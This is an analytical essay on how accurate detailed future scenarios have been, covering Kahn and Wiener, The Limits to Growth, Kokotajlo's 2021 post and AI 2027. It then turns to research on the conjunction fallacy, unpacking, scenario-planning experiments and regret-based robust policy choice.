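Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* contains scenarios, but the easiest part to score is a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (absurd), with 2 meaning a good prediction that came true and 3 meaning one that had not come true yet. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% met this standard.

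This rule is stricter than it looks. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. A true but unremarkable prediction therefore fails unless all the judges agree on it or at least one finds it remarkable. An invention that arrived late, in 2005 for example, also counts as a failure. The share of forecasts that came true may be somewhat above 45%, though probably not close to what Kahn and Wiener expected.

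They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that each innovation was very likely, though he also considers a milder reading, in which each only had a good chance. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%, so they must have thought the first hundred likelier than that. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score is 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Even at 65% each, the score would be 0.29.

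Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but fewer than half in every other field. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. Among the four worst-rated were human hibernation for months at a time and mining with nuclear explosives.

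Albright's explanation is that computing was following a sustained trend. Costs fell, so more people could build things, and what they built made the next improvement cheaper. He advises forecasters to look for such trends, which is sensible but easier with hindsight, since by 1967 aircraft had also been getting faster for decades. The economist John Kay points out that someone in 1966 who extrapolated the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Kahn and Wiener expected trends to continue, which made them wrong in most fields but right about computers.

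Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can say how good 45% is. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, and some of the items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were too vague to judge. The book also says it isn't trying to predict anything in particular, although it contains hundreds of statements that read like predictions.

### Why several scenarios fit *The Limits to Growth*

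*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a computer model, World3, that links population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution. In its "standard run", the economy keeps growing until resources become expensive to extract. Industry then has to put a growing share of its capital into extraction, industrial output falls, and food production and population decline later in the twenty-first century. Other runs assume more resources, better technology or deliberate limits on growth.

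In *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008), Graham Turner compared three of the 1972 runs with data for 1970 to 2000. The data matched the standard run well but were a poor match for the runs with comprehensive technology or a stabilised world. Many people took this as confirmation that the world was heading for collapse.

Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in *Update to limits to growth* (2021), with ten variables, about twenty more years of data and four scenarios from a later version of the model. This time two scenarios matched the data better than the standard run. One assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. In the other, the technology scenario, output declines but does not collapse. The stabilised world fitted worst, although Herrington noted that the differences were often still small and that the scenarios diverge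 much more after 2020.

Scenarios with opposite messages can agree for decades. Suppose an economy uses one unit of a resource this year and increases its use by 3% each year. A stock of 100 units lasts about 47 years, and a stock of 200 lasts about 66. If nothing slows consumption until the stock runs out, the two scenarios predict identical figures for the first 47 years, so we couldn't use data from that period to determine which is right. In World3 the curves bend earlier, because extraction costs rise as the stock shrinks, but most of the difference between scenarios still comes late. Emissions pathways that start together are also hard to distinguish using early data.

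So a good match up to 2020 is evidence that growth continued roughly as the model projected, but extending the 1972 trends in a straight line would also have predicted this for several variables. The match is weak evidence about the downturn, which made the book famous. Herrington's scenarios also come from a version of the model that its creators revised in 2004, so the match with earlier decades is partly with data they already had.

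In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit the historical data better, then ran the model forward. Growth still turned into collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later than before, so the collapse doesn't depend on the exact numbers chosen in 1972. The closer fit doesn't count as a successful forecast, because the researchers adjusted the model to match that data. World3 has been roughly right about the growth phase, but its disputed claim that collapse will follow is only now becoming testable.

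### "What 2026 looks like", year by year

Kokotajlo published his first dated scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It has a short entry for each year.

| Year | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Large models handle images as well as text; people pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out in November, and its paid version in early 2023 |
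| 2023 | Enormous hype; the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train; many new apps don't work yet | Broadly right |
| 2024 | Companies refine their models and train nothing much bigger; the hype fades; the United States restricts chip exports to China | The largest models were about the size he gave, but the hype grew; the restrictions had begun in late 2022 |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts; companies gain more by running models for longer before they answer | AI had beaten people at Diplomacy in late 2022; models that "reason" for longer appeared in 2024 |
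| 2026 | AI assistants do valuable work, though world economic growth has not sped up; AI propaganda is powerful | Coding assistants are in wide use; the propaganda has mattered much less than he expected |

The entry for 2025 is the most impressive. In 2021, when most of the excitement was about making models bigger, he expected the next gains to come from letting them work longer on each answer. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is close to outside estimates for the biggest models of the time.

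Scott Alexander praises this earlier post in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He jokes that Kokotajlo got everything right, then lists the export controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions. Two of those three events happened, but earlier than forecast. A yes-or-no test that included dates would count both as misses, but the forecast was still useful to a reader who wanted to know whether Washington would cut off China's supply of chips.

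The post is also a clear case of selection bias, since few people would discuss a 2021 blog post that had turned out wrong. *AI 2027* is the better test because people already knew of its lead author, and many were following it before any results came in.

### The first grades for *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 early the next year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

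| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench forecast was poor. The best score was 72% when the forecast was made, and a prediction of no change would have been closer. The valuation shows how unstable a pace score is in the first few months. The rise was predicted to take two months from publication and took six, so a delay of only four months meant progress at a third of the predicted speed.

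The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions concern computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first, which gives 58–66%. Averaging the predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors reasonably preferred categories because computing power was never the main uncertainty, but the choice affects the projected dates. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 58% of that pace it would arrive around August 2028, and at 84% in July 2027.

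The result for the length of software tasks that AI can do also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the erroneous graph published with the story. Under the rule about fixing claims in advance, the graph should count, because that is what readers saw.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the authors, replying to Second Thoughts, a newsletter that had examined the 65% figure, said the score was low mainly because they now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had believed. By their revised estimate, the speedup had only reached the level the scenario had assumed at the start by the end of the year. METR had meanwhile run a randomised trial in which experienced developers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use the AI tools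 of early 2025.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to 70–90% of the predicted pace. Some of the rise may come from a change in method, since the group had dropped old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among its worst. Its largest error was on how much the public cares about AI. A survey showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to the group, which wondered whether it had chosen the wrong measure. It may be right, but it questioned the measure only after its prediction had failed, so the doubt should not count in its favor.

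They were more critical of their story. Its early 2026 section, on automated coding, held up well, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", did not. There, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a national priority, and the story even names the site of the new data centre, the Tianwan nuclear power station. The authors think they would have heard by now if anything like the merger had happened. They were about right that Chinese models would be six months behind (an analysis they cite estimates the gap at seven). They no longer believe that the leading companies are as secure against hackers as the story describes.

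### What outsiders found

*Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's review from autumn 2025, found progress only about a month behind the story. It reports that everything due by August had essentially happened by the end of September, though it notes that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The story came out in April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six. That is 83% of the predicted pace, which is closer to the authors' own figure than "one month" suggests.

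The harshest outside assessment of *AI 2027* is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google, and about 16 minutes at OpenAI after Naam adjusted for unclear requests and broken tools. He calculates that *AI 2027* overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can handle by a factor of more than 100, and that the gap is growing.

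The authors could reply that they never predicted this quantity. Their curve is for benchmark tasks, timed by how long a competent outsider needs, and they warned that real work might differ. Naam acknowledges this. An expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster than an outsider, which would explain a factor of ten in the gap but leave another factor of ten or more unexplained. But the story is about research inside a company, so Naam's figures are more relevant to it.

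Even progress on the benchmark appears to be behind the forecast. The scenario's 2025 model has AI completing tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. An estimate that Naam cites from Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put the best systems of that autumn at 30 to 40 hours. That figure would have to grow three- to fourfold within weeks to reach 120 hours.

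### From 2027 to 2029 and back

The authors have moved their own dates considerably since they wrote the story, first later and then earlier. The table gives their medians. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, and a superhuman AI researcher is AI that it would rather keep than its whole research staff.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
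| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher around 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

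Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in press coverage of the first shift. The milestones in the table differ, which makes comparison awkward. The AI Futures Project then reported the first move back towards earlier dates in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They said they were somewhat more confident, partly because three different methods of forecasting the automated coder gave similar answers.

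Less than three months later they changed their minds again. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks, and on 5 November it reported that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. By this measure, reality is five months ahead of the story. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They don't yet know why the model was wrong.

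"Five months ahead" describes only one quantity, and the estimate is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.24, and reality would probably be behind the scenario. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Naam mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

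The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the authors are moving in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why people needed a METR report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. The complaint is reasonable for forecasters who update every quarter, though AI companies have motives to exaggerate.

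Revising a forecast is reasonable, but an author with five published dates can later point to whichever was best. The fair procedure is to score each forecast separately, as it stood. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the story will have had the year right, but the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland held when they published it will have been too late. The group's forecasts since August assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date will not count against them if governments or companies slow development.

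### Which kinds of claim came true

| Type of claim | Came true | Did not, or not as described |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Businesses adopt computers everywhere; AI gains from working longer on each answer; coding agents spread | AI hype fades in 2024; AI propaganda becomes powerful |
| Magnitude | Size of the largest training run in 2024; the leading AI company's revenue in 2025 | SWE-bench score; the leading company's advantage over its rivals |
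| Date | Most AI agents due in August 2025, about a month late | Diplomacy and chip controls, both well over a year too late in the forecast; most of Kahn and Wiener's inventions outside computing |
| Institution | The United States restricts chip exports | The Chinese government merges its AI projects |
| Named event | AI matches people at Diplomacy | The data centre at Tianwan |

Detailed scenarios have been most accurate about direction, at least in computing. They predicted magnitudes better than one might expect when these followed from an easily measured trend, such as revenue or computing power. The story's revenue forecast may also hold. It puts the leading company's annual revenue at $55 billion in 2026, and *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August, after tripling in a year. At the same rate, it would reach about $58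 billion by December.

Claims about governments were less accurate. There are too few to generalise from, but the ending of *AI 2027* depends on a claim of this kind, the committee's vote.

The table leaves out some claims because nobody can score them. A commenter on a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that benchmarks and revenue get precise grades, while the story's claims about whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended get none. Another commenter quotes Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of AI timelines. The forecast was close on how much companies would spend and how far the price of computing would fall, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. That one error was enough to make the date wrong, even though most of the inputs were about right. A scenario can likewise get its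 ending wrong because of one mistaken detail, even if most of the others are correct.

### Did everyone already know?

A sceptic could say that the successful predictions were common knowledge and that the specific details the authors added mostly failed. This objection has considerable merit for the parts of *AI 2027* whose dates have passed. The authors say that one long passage about how companies train AI described what was already true when they published it, and they call it an easy prediction. Other forecasters made the same benchmark error. Those surveyed about AI in 2025 expected 88% on SWE-bench by December, and the actual figure was 81%.

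Revenue is an exception. The survey's respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas *AI 2027* was within about 10% for the largest of them. The two questions are not identical, but *AI 2027* seems to have been more accurate than informed opinion here. It also compares well with many of the public claims that *2025 in AI predictions* grades, such as Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, though those claims are easy to improve on.

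The objection is much weaker against the 2021 post. That same month, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict how AI would do on several benchmarks. They expected the best system to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and it solved 50%. The forecasters expected much slower progress than Kokotajlo did. Some AI researchers may have shared his view, but it was not the informed consensus, and it was right about the pace of progress, which mattered most.

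*AI 2027* differs from other forecasts in its account of 2027, which none of the 2025 grades test directly. Even benchmark results are weaker evidence for judging that account than one would hope because, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains, two people can expect the same scores and disagree about how far those scores measure progress towards human-level AI.

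At least one critic has published a rival forecast. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The author made the forecast public because gloating wouldn't count otherwise. The first prediction is easy to compare with the story, but people may well argue about "meaningfully" in the second, since METR already attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

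## Do scenarios improve judgement or distort it?

People act on scenarios long before anyone can score their accuracy, so the effect of scenarios on judgement matters too. Consultants recommend scenario planning as a cure for overconfidence, because it makes managers think about futures they would otherwise ignore. But psychologists have found that describing a future in detail can make it seem more likely than it is. Both effects have experimental evidence behind them, and they probably have the same cause.

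### The invasion of Poland

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, because every future with both events includes the suspension, but it was more than three times as high. The differences were smaller in two similar tests.

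| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% | 3.4 |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in American oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% | 1.4 |

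*Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group can't have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because nobody had mentioned an invasion to them.

The fallacy is to rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In the most famous example, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second. Doctors made the same mistake about symptoms 91% of the time. Statistical training helped mainly when the comparison was obvious. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error when they rated the two statements directly, but 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it when the statements were part of a longer list.

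Some psychologists think part of the problem is the word "probability", which has several everyday meanings. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman got a similar result without using the word. They let students bet on one of several sequences of dice rolls, and 65% of those playing for real money chose a sequence that could win only if a shorter one they could have chosen also won.

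### Why a cause makes an outcome feel likelier

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is, given its cause, than how likely the two are together. Suppose an analyst gives a Russian invasion a 1% chance, and a suspension of relations a 30% chance if the invasion happens. The chance of both is 0.3%. But the analyst, picturing an angry White House after an invasion, thinks of the 30% first and so overestimates the chance of both.

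Answers to a question about heart attacks support this explanation. The psychologists asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. Most (58%) wrongly chose the second. When the psychologists changed the question so that the man over 55 was a different person, which broke the link between age and illness, only 29% made the error.

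In stories about crimes, adding a motive raised the apparent probability most reliably when the motive explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself, and wasn't obvious. The last condition may be why the effect was smaller for oil, since a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. Unfortunately, scenario writers look for the same three qualities in a cause.

The Istanbul result is less damaging to scenarios than it appears, though. The two groups' answers can't both be right, but the figures don't show which is wrong. Forecasters who read only about a suspension may not have thought of Poland, in which case 0.14% was too low and reading the story corrected an oversight. Neither event happened in 1983, but one year is too little evidence to distinguish a chance of about one in 700 from one of about one in 200.

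Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set limits on its probability, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they warn of a bias towards outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. Failure may be just as probable, but it can happen in many ways that each seem unlikely, so no single scenario for it is convincing.

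### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

Splitting an outcome into described cases, which psychologists call unpacking, can raise the total probability people give it in much the same way. Suppose the labour economist asks a colleague how likely it is that machines will do most jobs by 2045, and he says 10%. If she instead asks him separately about cheap robots, better office software, a government programme and any other route to the same result, he might answer 8%, 9%, 4% and 5%, which add up to 26% for the same outcome.

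One reason may be that a specific description brings examples to mind more easily than a general one. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, and their median was 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also fits that description. The same effect presumably applies to imagined futures.

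Philip Tetlock tested how scenarios affect political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Bryan Caplan, Hanson's critic, summarizes them in a post for Econlib (2006). Tetlock asked the experts to imagine various ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. For Canada, they considered increasingly specific sequences, such as Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces staying with Ontario, and Alberta considering closer ties with the United States. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%.

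Probabilities that add up to 158% are an error whatever later happened to Canada. Suppose someone sells a ticket on each possible outcome, only one of which can occur, and each ticket pays £100 if its outcome happens. An expert who valued the tickets according to these probabilities would pay £158 for the full set and collect £100.

Forecasts also became less accurate, because the experts had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios, because it depends on how the two cases turned out. If Tetlock had asked about the Soviet Union a few years before it collapsed, the same exercise might have improved the forecasts. Nobody knows in advance whether the events in a scenario about a transformative future will happen.

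The experts most affected were "foxes" who specialised in the country concerned. In Tetlock's terms, foxes are open-minded people who draw on many ideas, while "hedgehogs" rely on one big theory. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. Specialist knowledge may have strengthened the effect, since someone who knows Alberta's politics well can easily add convincing details to a story set there. Tetlock adds that with such vivid stories, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

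### Tests of scenario planning

Researchers have rarely tested scenario planning as organisations use it. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched the literature at length and found only three experiments on whether it affects managers' judgement, all with students as participants. Two of them measured confidence and got opposite results.

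Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that scenarios made people less confident. MBA students forecast quantities of their own choice, such as a profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each figure. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the earlier ones were too narrow. People often do give ranges that are too narrow, but we can't tell from the widening alone whether these students had. The study also had no control group, so some students might have widened their ranges because they were answering a second time.

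In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates forecast things like the world population and the murder rate in Chicago up to five decades ahead. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group who read none.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports the third experiment, which involved 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as "a 20% chance of failure" instead of "an 80% chance of success". It also improved the students' ratings of their own decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but people who have just spent time on a careful procedure may well think they decided carefully.

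Phadnis and colleagues instead tested working professionals in three one-day workshops, at a state transport department, a port and a federal agency. The participants, who included freight company owners, transport executives and government planners, advised on real investments in roads, railways and ports for the next thirty years. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group discussed its scenario and judged the investments within it, then compared results with the other groups. Participants gave their overall advice before the exercise, after the first scenario and after seeing all the scenarios.

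At the port, about 70% of judgements changed between the first questionnaire and the last, but average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty. The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. After the first scenario, 63% of changed judgements became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 31% when the group had found it wasteful. People who had been certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as other participants.

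Some of this apparent learning may be distortion. The questionnaire asked what the agency should do, without assuming that the scenario would happen. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so participants had no reason to think theirs more likely than the others, yet they still tended to recommend investments that suited it. They may also have learned something true about an investment from the discussion. Some of the effect probably comes from participants sticking to the votes they had cast an hour earlier on how useful each investment was.

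The most practical result came from the federal workshop, where 27 experts chose how to invest in each of 13 types of infrastructure. Their options ranged from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside money for later. After the experts worked with several scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for the two most flexible rose from 20% to 34%. However, the questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each option was, and there was no control group. The statistical test also treated all 351 recommendations as independent although they came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than the published significance level implies.

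Two other experiments suggest that scenarios improve choices. Participants in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) used a computer tool to explore strategies, some with scenarios and others with forecasts. Both groups explored the options similarly, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which did well across the whole range of uncertainties. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, people played a business game in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Imagining several scenarios helped them switch, though how much it helped depended on how well they had been doing.

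Neither result shows that scenarios made people better at judging probabilities. People can choose a safer strategy because a scenario has led them to overestimate the chance of a disaster. Whether that choice is good depends on what they give up for the added safety.

### A trial with scored forecasts

The strongest test compared scenario training with other training and scored the resulting forecasts against real events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes this test, which was part of the American forecasting tournament that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project entered. The project randomly assigned its first-year forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and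 use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, a mistake that Tetlock, a co-author, had seen in the experts he studied.

Forecasters worked alone, worked alone but could see other people's forecasts, or worked in teams. The table averages the scores for these three arrangements on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower scores are better. This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question gives 0.5.

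| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenarios | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Overall, people with scenario training forecast better than people with no training, but training in probability, which taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence, helped more. Scenario training lowered the average error score by about 9% in the first week and by very little after that. Perhaps imagining possibilities is most useful before much news has arrived, which would be encouraging for long-range forecasting, where there is hardly any.

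But the questions stayed open for only about three months on average, and were about events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The forecasters also learned a method for thinking through questions on their own, rather than reading someone else's detailed story. Because the course combined scenarios with warnings about their misuse, the experiment can't separate their effects. Mellers and colleagues dropped the scenario course in the second year and kept the more effective course.

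### Why the results differ

People may give more weight to whatever a scenario describes, which could explain most of these results. The added weight improves their judgement if they had been ignoring that possibility, but distorts it if they had already allowed for it. Schoemaker similarly suggests that scenarios use one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence.

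The same stories can therefore improve one answer and make another worse. Suppose the labour economist gives four possible futures probabilities of 10%, 30%, 35% and 25%, and expects an average wage of $20 to $35 an hour. She then spends a month on a detailed story about the first future, in which wages collapse. Her range widens to $10 to $35, which is an improvement if she had been overconfident. But she also raises the first future to 40% without lowering the other three, so her probabilities add up to 130%. A researcher who measured only her range would report that scenarios reduce overconfidence, and one who measured only her probabilities would report that they cause confusion.

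In the investment studies, people mostly avoided this problem because they could judge an option within each scenario without saying how likely the scenario was. That makes scenarios safer for comparing plans than for estimating the chance of an event.

Kuhn and Sniezek's result fits less well, because their students became more confident about quantities. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the control group or familiarity with the task may explain the difference, since Schoemaker's students chose subjects they knew. But familiarity can't fully explain it, because Tetlock's specialists knew their countries well and were the most affected, while the transport experts knew their region and their average confidence stayed the same. A single story might also raise confidence by making one path seem obvious, as Morgan and Keith feared, but Kuhn and Sniezek found that confidence also rose with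 several stories.

### What protects a reader

The usual advice is to read several contrasting scenarios, and this has been tested to some extent. In the transport workshops, reading one scenario shifted participants' judgement in its direction. After seeing all of them, participants preferred more flexible plans but did not become more confident. But Tetlock's experts also considered many scenarios, and their probabilities rose until they added up to more than 100%. Reading contrasting scenarios may therefore keep any one from dominating people's judgement, but people can still overestimate how likely they all are.

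None of these experiments directly tested labels that separate asserted from illustrative detail. One version of the Linda problem suggests that such labels would help only partly. In that version, different groups of students rated how likely a statement about Linda was, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Statement about Linda | Average rating |
|---|---|
| She is a bank teller | 3.3 |
| She is a bank teller, whether or not she is active in the feminist movement | 3.9 |
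| She is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement | 4.5 |

The first two statements mean the same thing. Yet mentioning feminism raised the rating half as much as asserting it did, even though the words "whether or not" made clear that the detail was optional. Similarly, readers may understand a label such as "we chose this company's name only to make the story concrete" and still find the story more convincing because of the name. A researcher could test this by giving one group a scenario with labels and another the same scenario without them, then asking both how likely the main outcome is.

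The successful scenario course described in *Better forecasting* included checking that probabilities add up to 100%, along with assumptions, driving forces and best and worst cases, but nobody tested the check separately there. The check catches an inconsistency but doesn't show where it came from. If the economist divides her four probabilities by 1.3, they add up to 100% again, but the future she wrote about still has a 31% chance, three times what she gave it before. To correct that, she has to ask whether she learned anything during the month that justified raising that probability.

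Two simpler prompts have reduced errors in experiments. When Tversky and Kahneman asked untrained students for percentages in the health survey, 65% wrongly gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated the share of men over 55, to 25% when the question asked how many men out of 100, and to 11% with both changes.

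Readers of scenarios could borrow both prompts by imagining 100 possible futures and counting those with the broad outcome, then those that also contain the story's cause. Nobody knows whether this works as well for a society in 2045 as for heart attacks, where people can picture individual patients. Writing down the broad estimate before reading the scenario would also help. A reader whose estimate then rises from 10% to 30% can look for a new argument or fact that justifies the change, and move back towards 10% if there isn't one.

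## How can scenarios guide decisions when no one knows which will happen?

A minister can learn from a scenario without believing it will happen. Suppose a labour economist describes a future in which machines do most jobs. The minister's retraining programme would help hardly anyone in that future, because there would be few jobs left to train for. The programme has that weakness whether the scenario has a 2% or a 60% chance of happening. The probability matters later, when the minister decides how much to spend on fixing it.

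### Three policies in three futures

The economist scores three policies in each of her futures for 2045. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Policy | Machines do few jobs | Machines do about half | Machines do most jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Benefits that rise with unemployment | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| A permanent income for everyone | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Each policy is best in one future, so the minister has to trade them off. She can do this without probabilities by comparing the policies' regret in each future. A policy's regret is the gap between its score and the best score any of the policies gets in that future. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes use this measure in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, and take it from the statistician L. J. Savage.

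| Policy | Regret if few | Regret if half | Regret if most | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Benefits that rise with unemployment | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A permanent income for everyone | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

If the minister chooses the benefits, she will be at most four points short of the best she could have done. RAND calls a policy robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and when people with different values do the scoring.

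Now suppose she learns that there is an 80% chance that machines will do few jobs and a 10% chance of each of the other two futures. Retraining then has an expected score of 8.2, the benefits 5.9 and the permanent income 3.7. The benefits, the robust choice, would score 2.3 points less than retraining on average. She might accept the lower average if a score of 0 means hunger, but if the scores already reflect how bad hunger is, she would be counting it twice.

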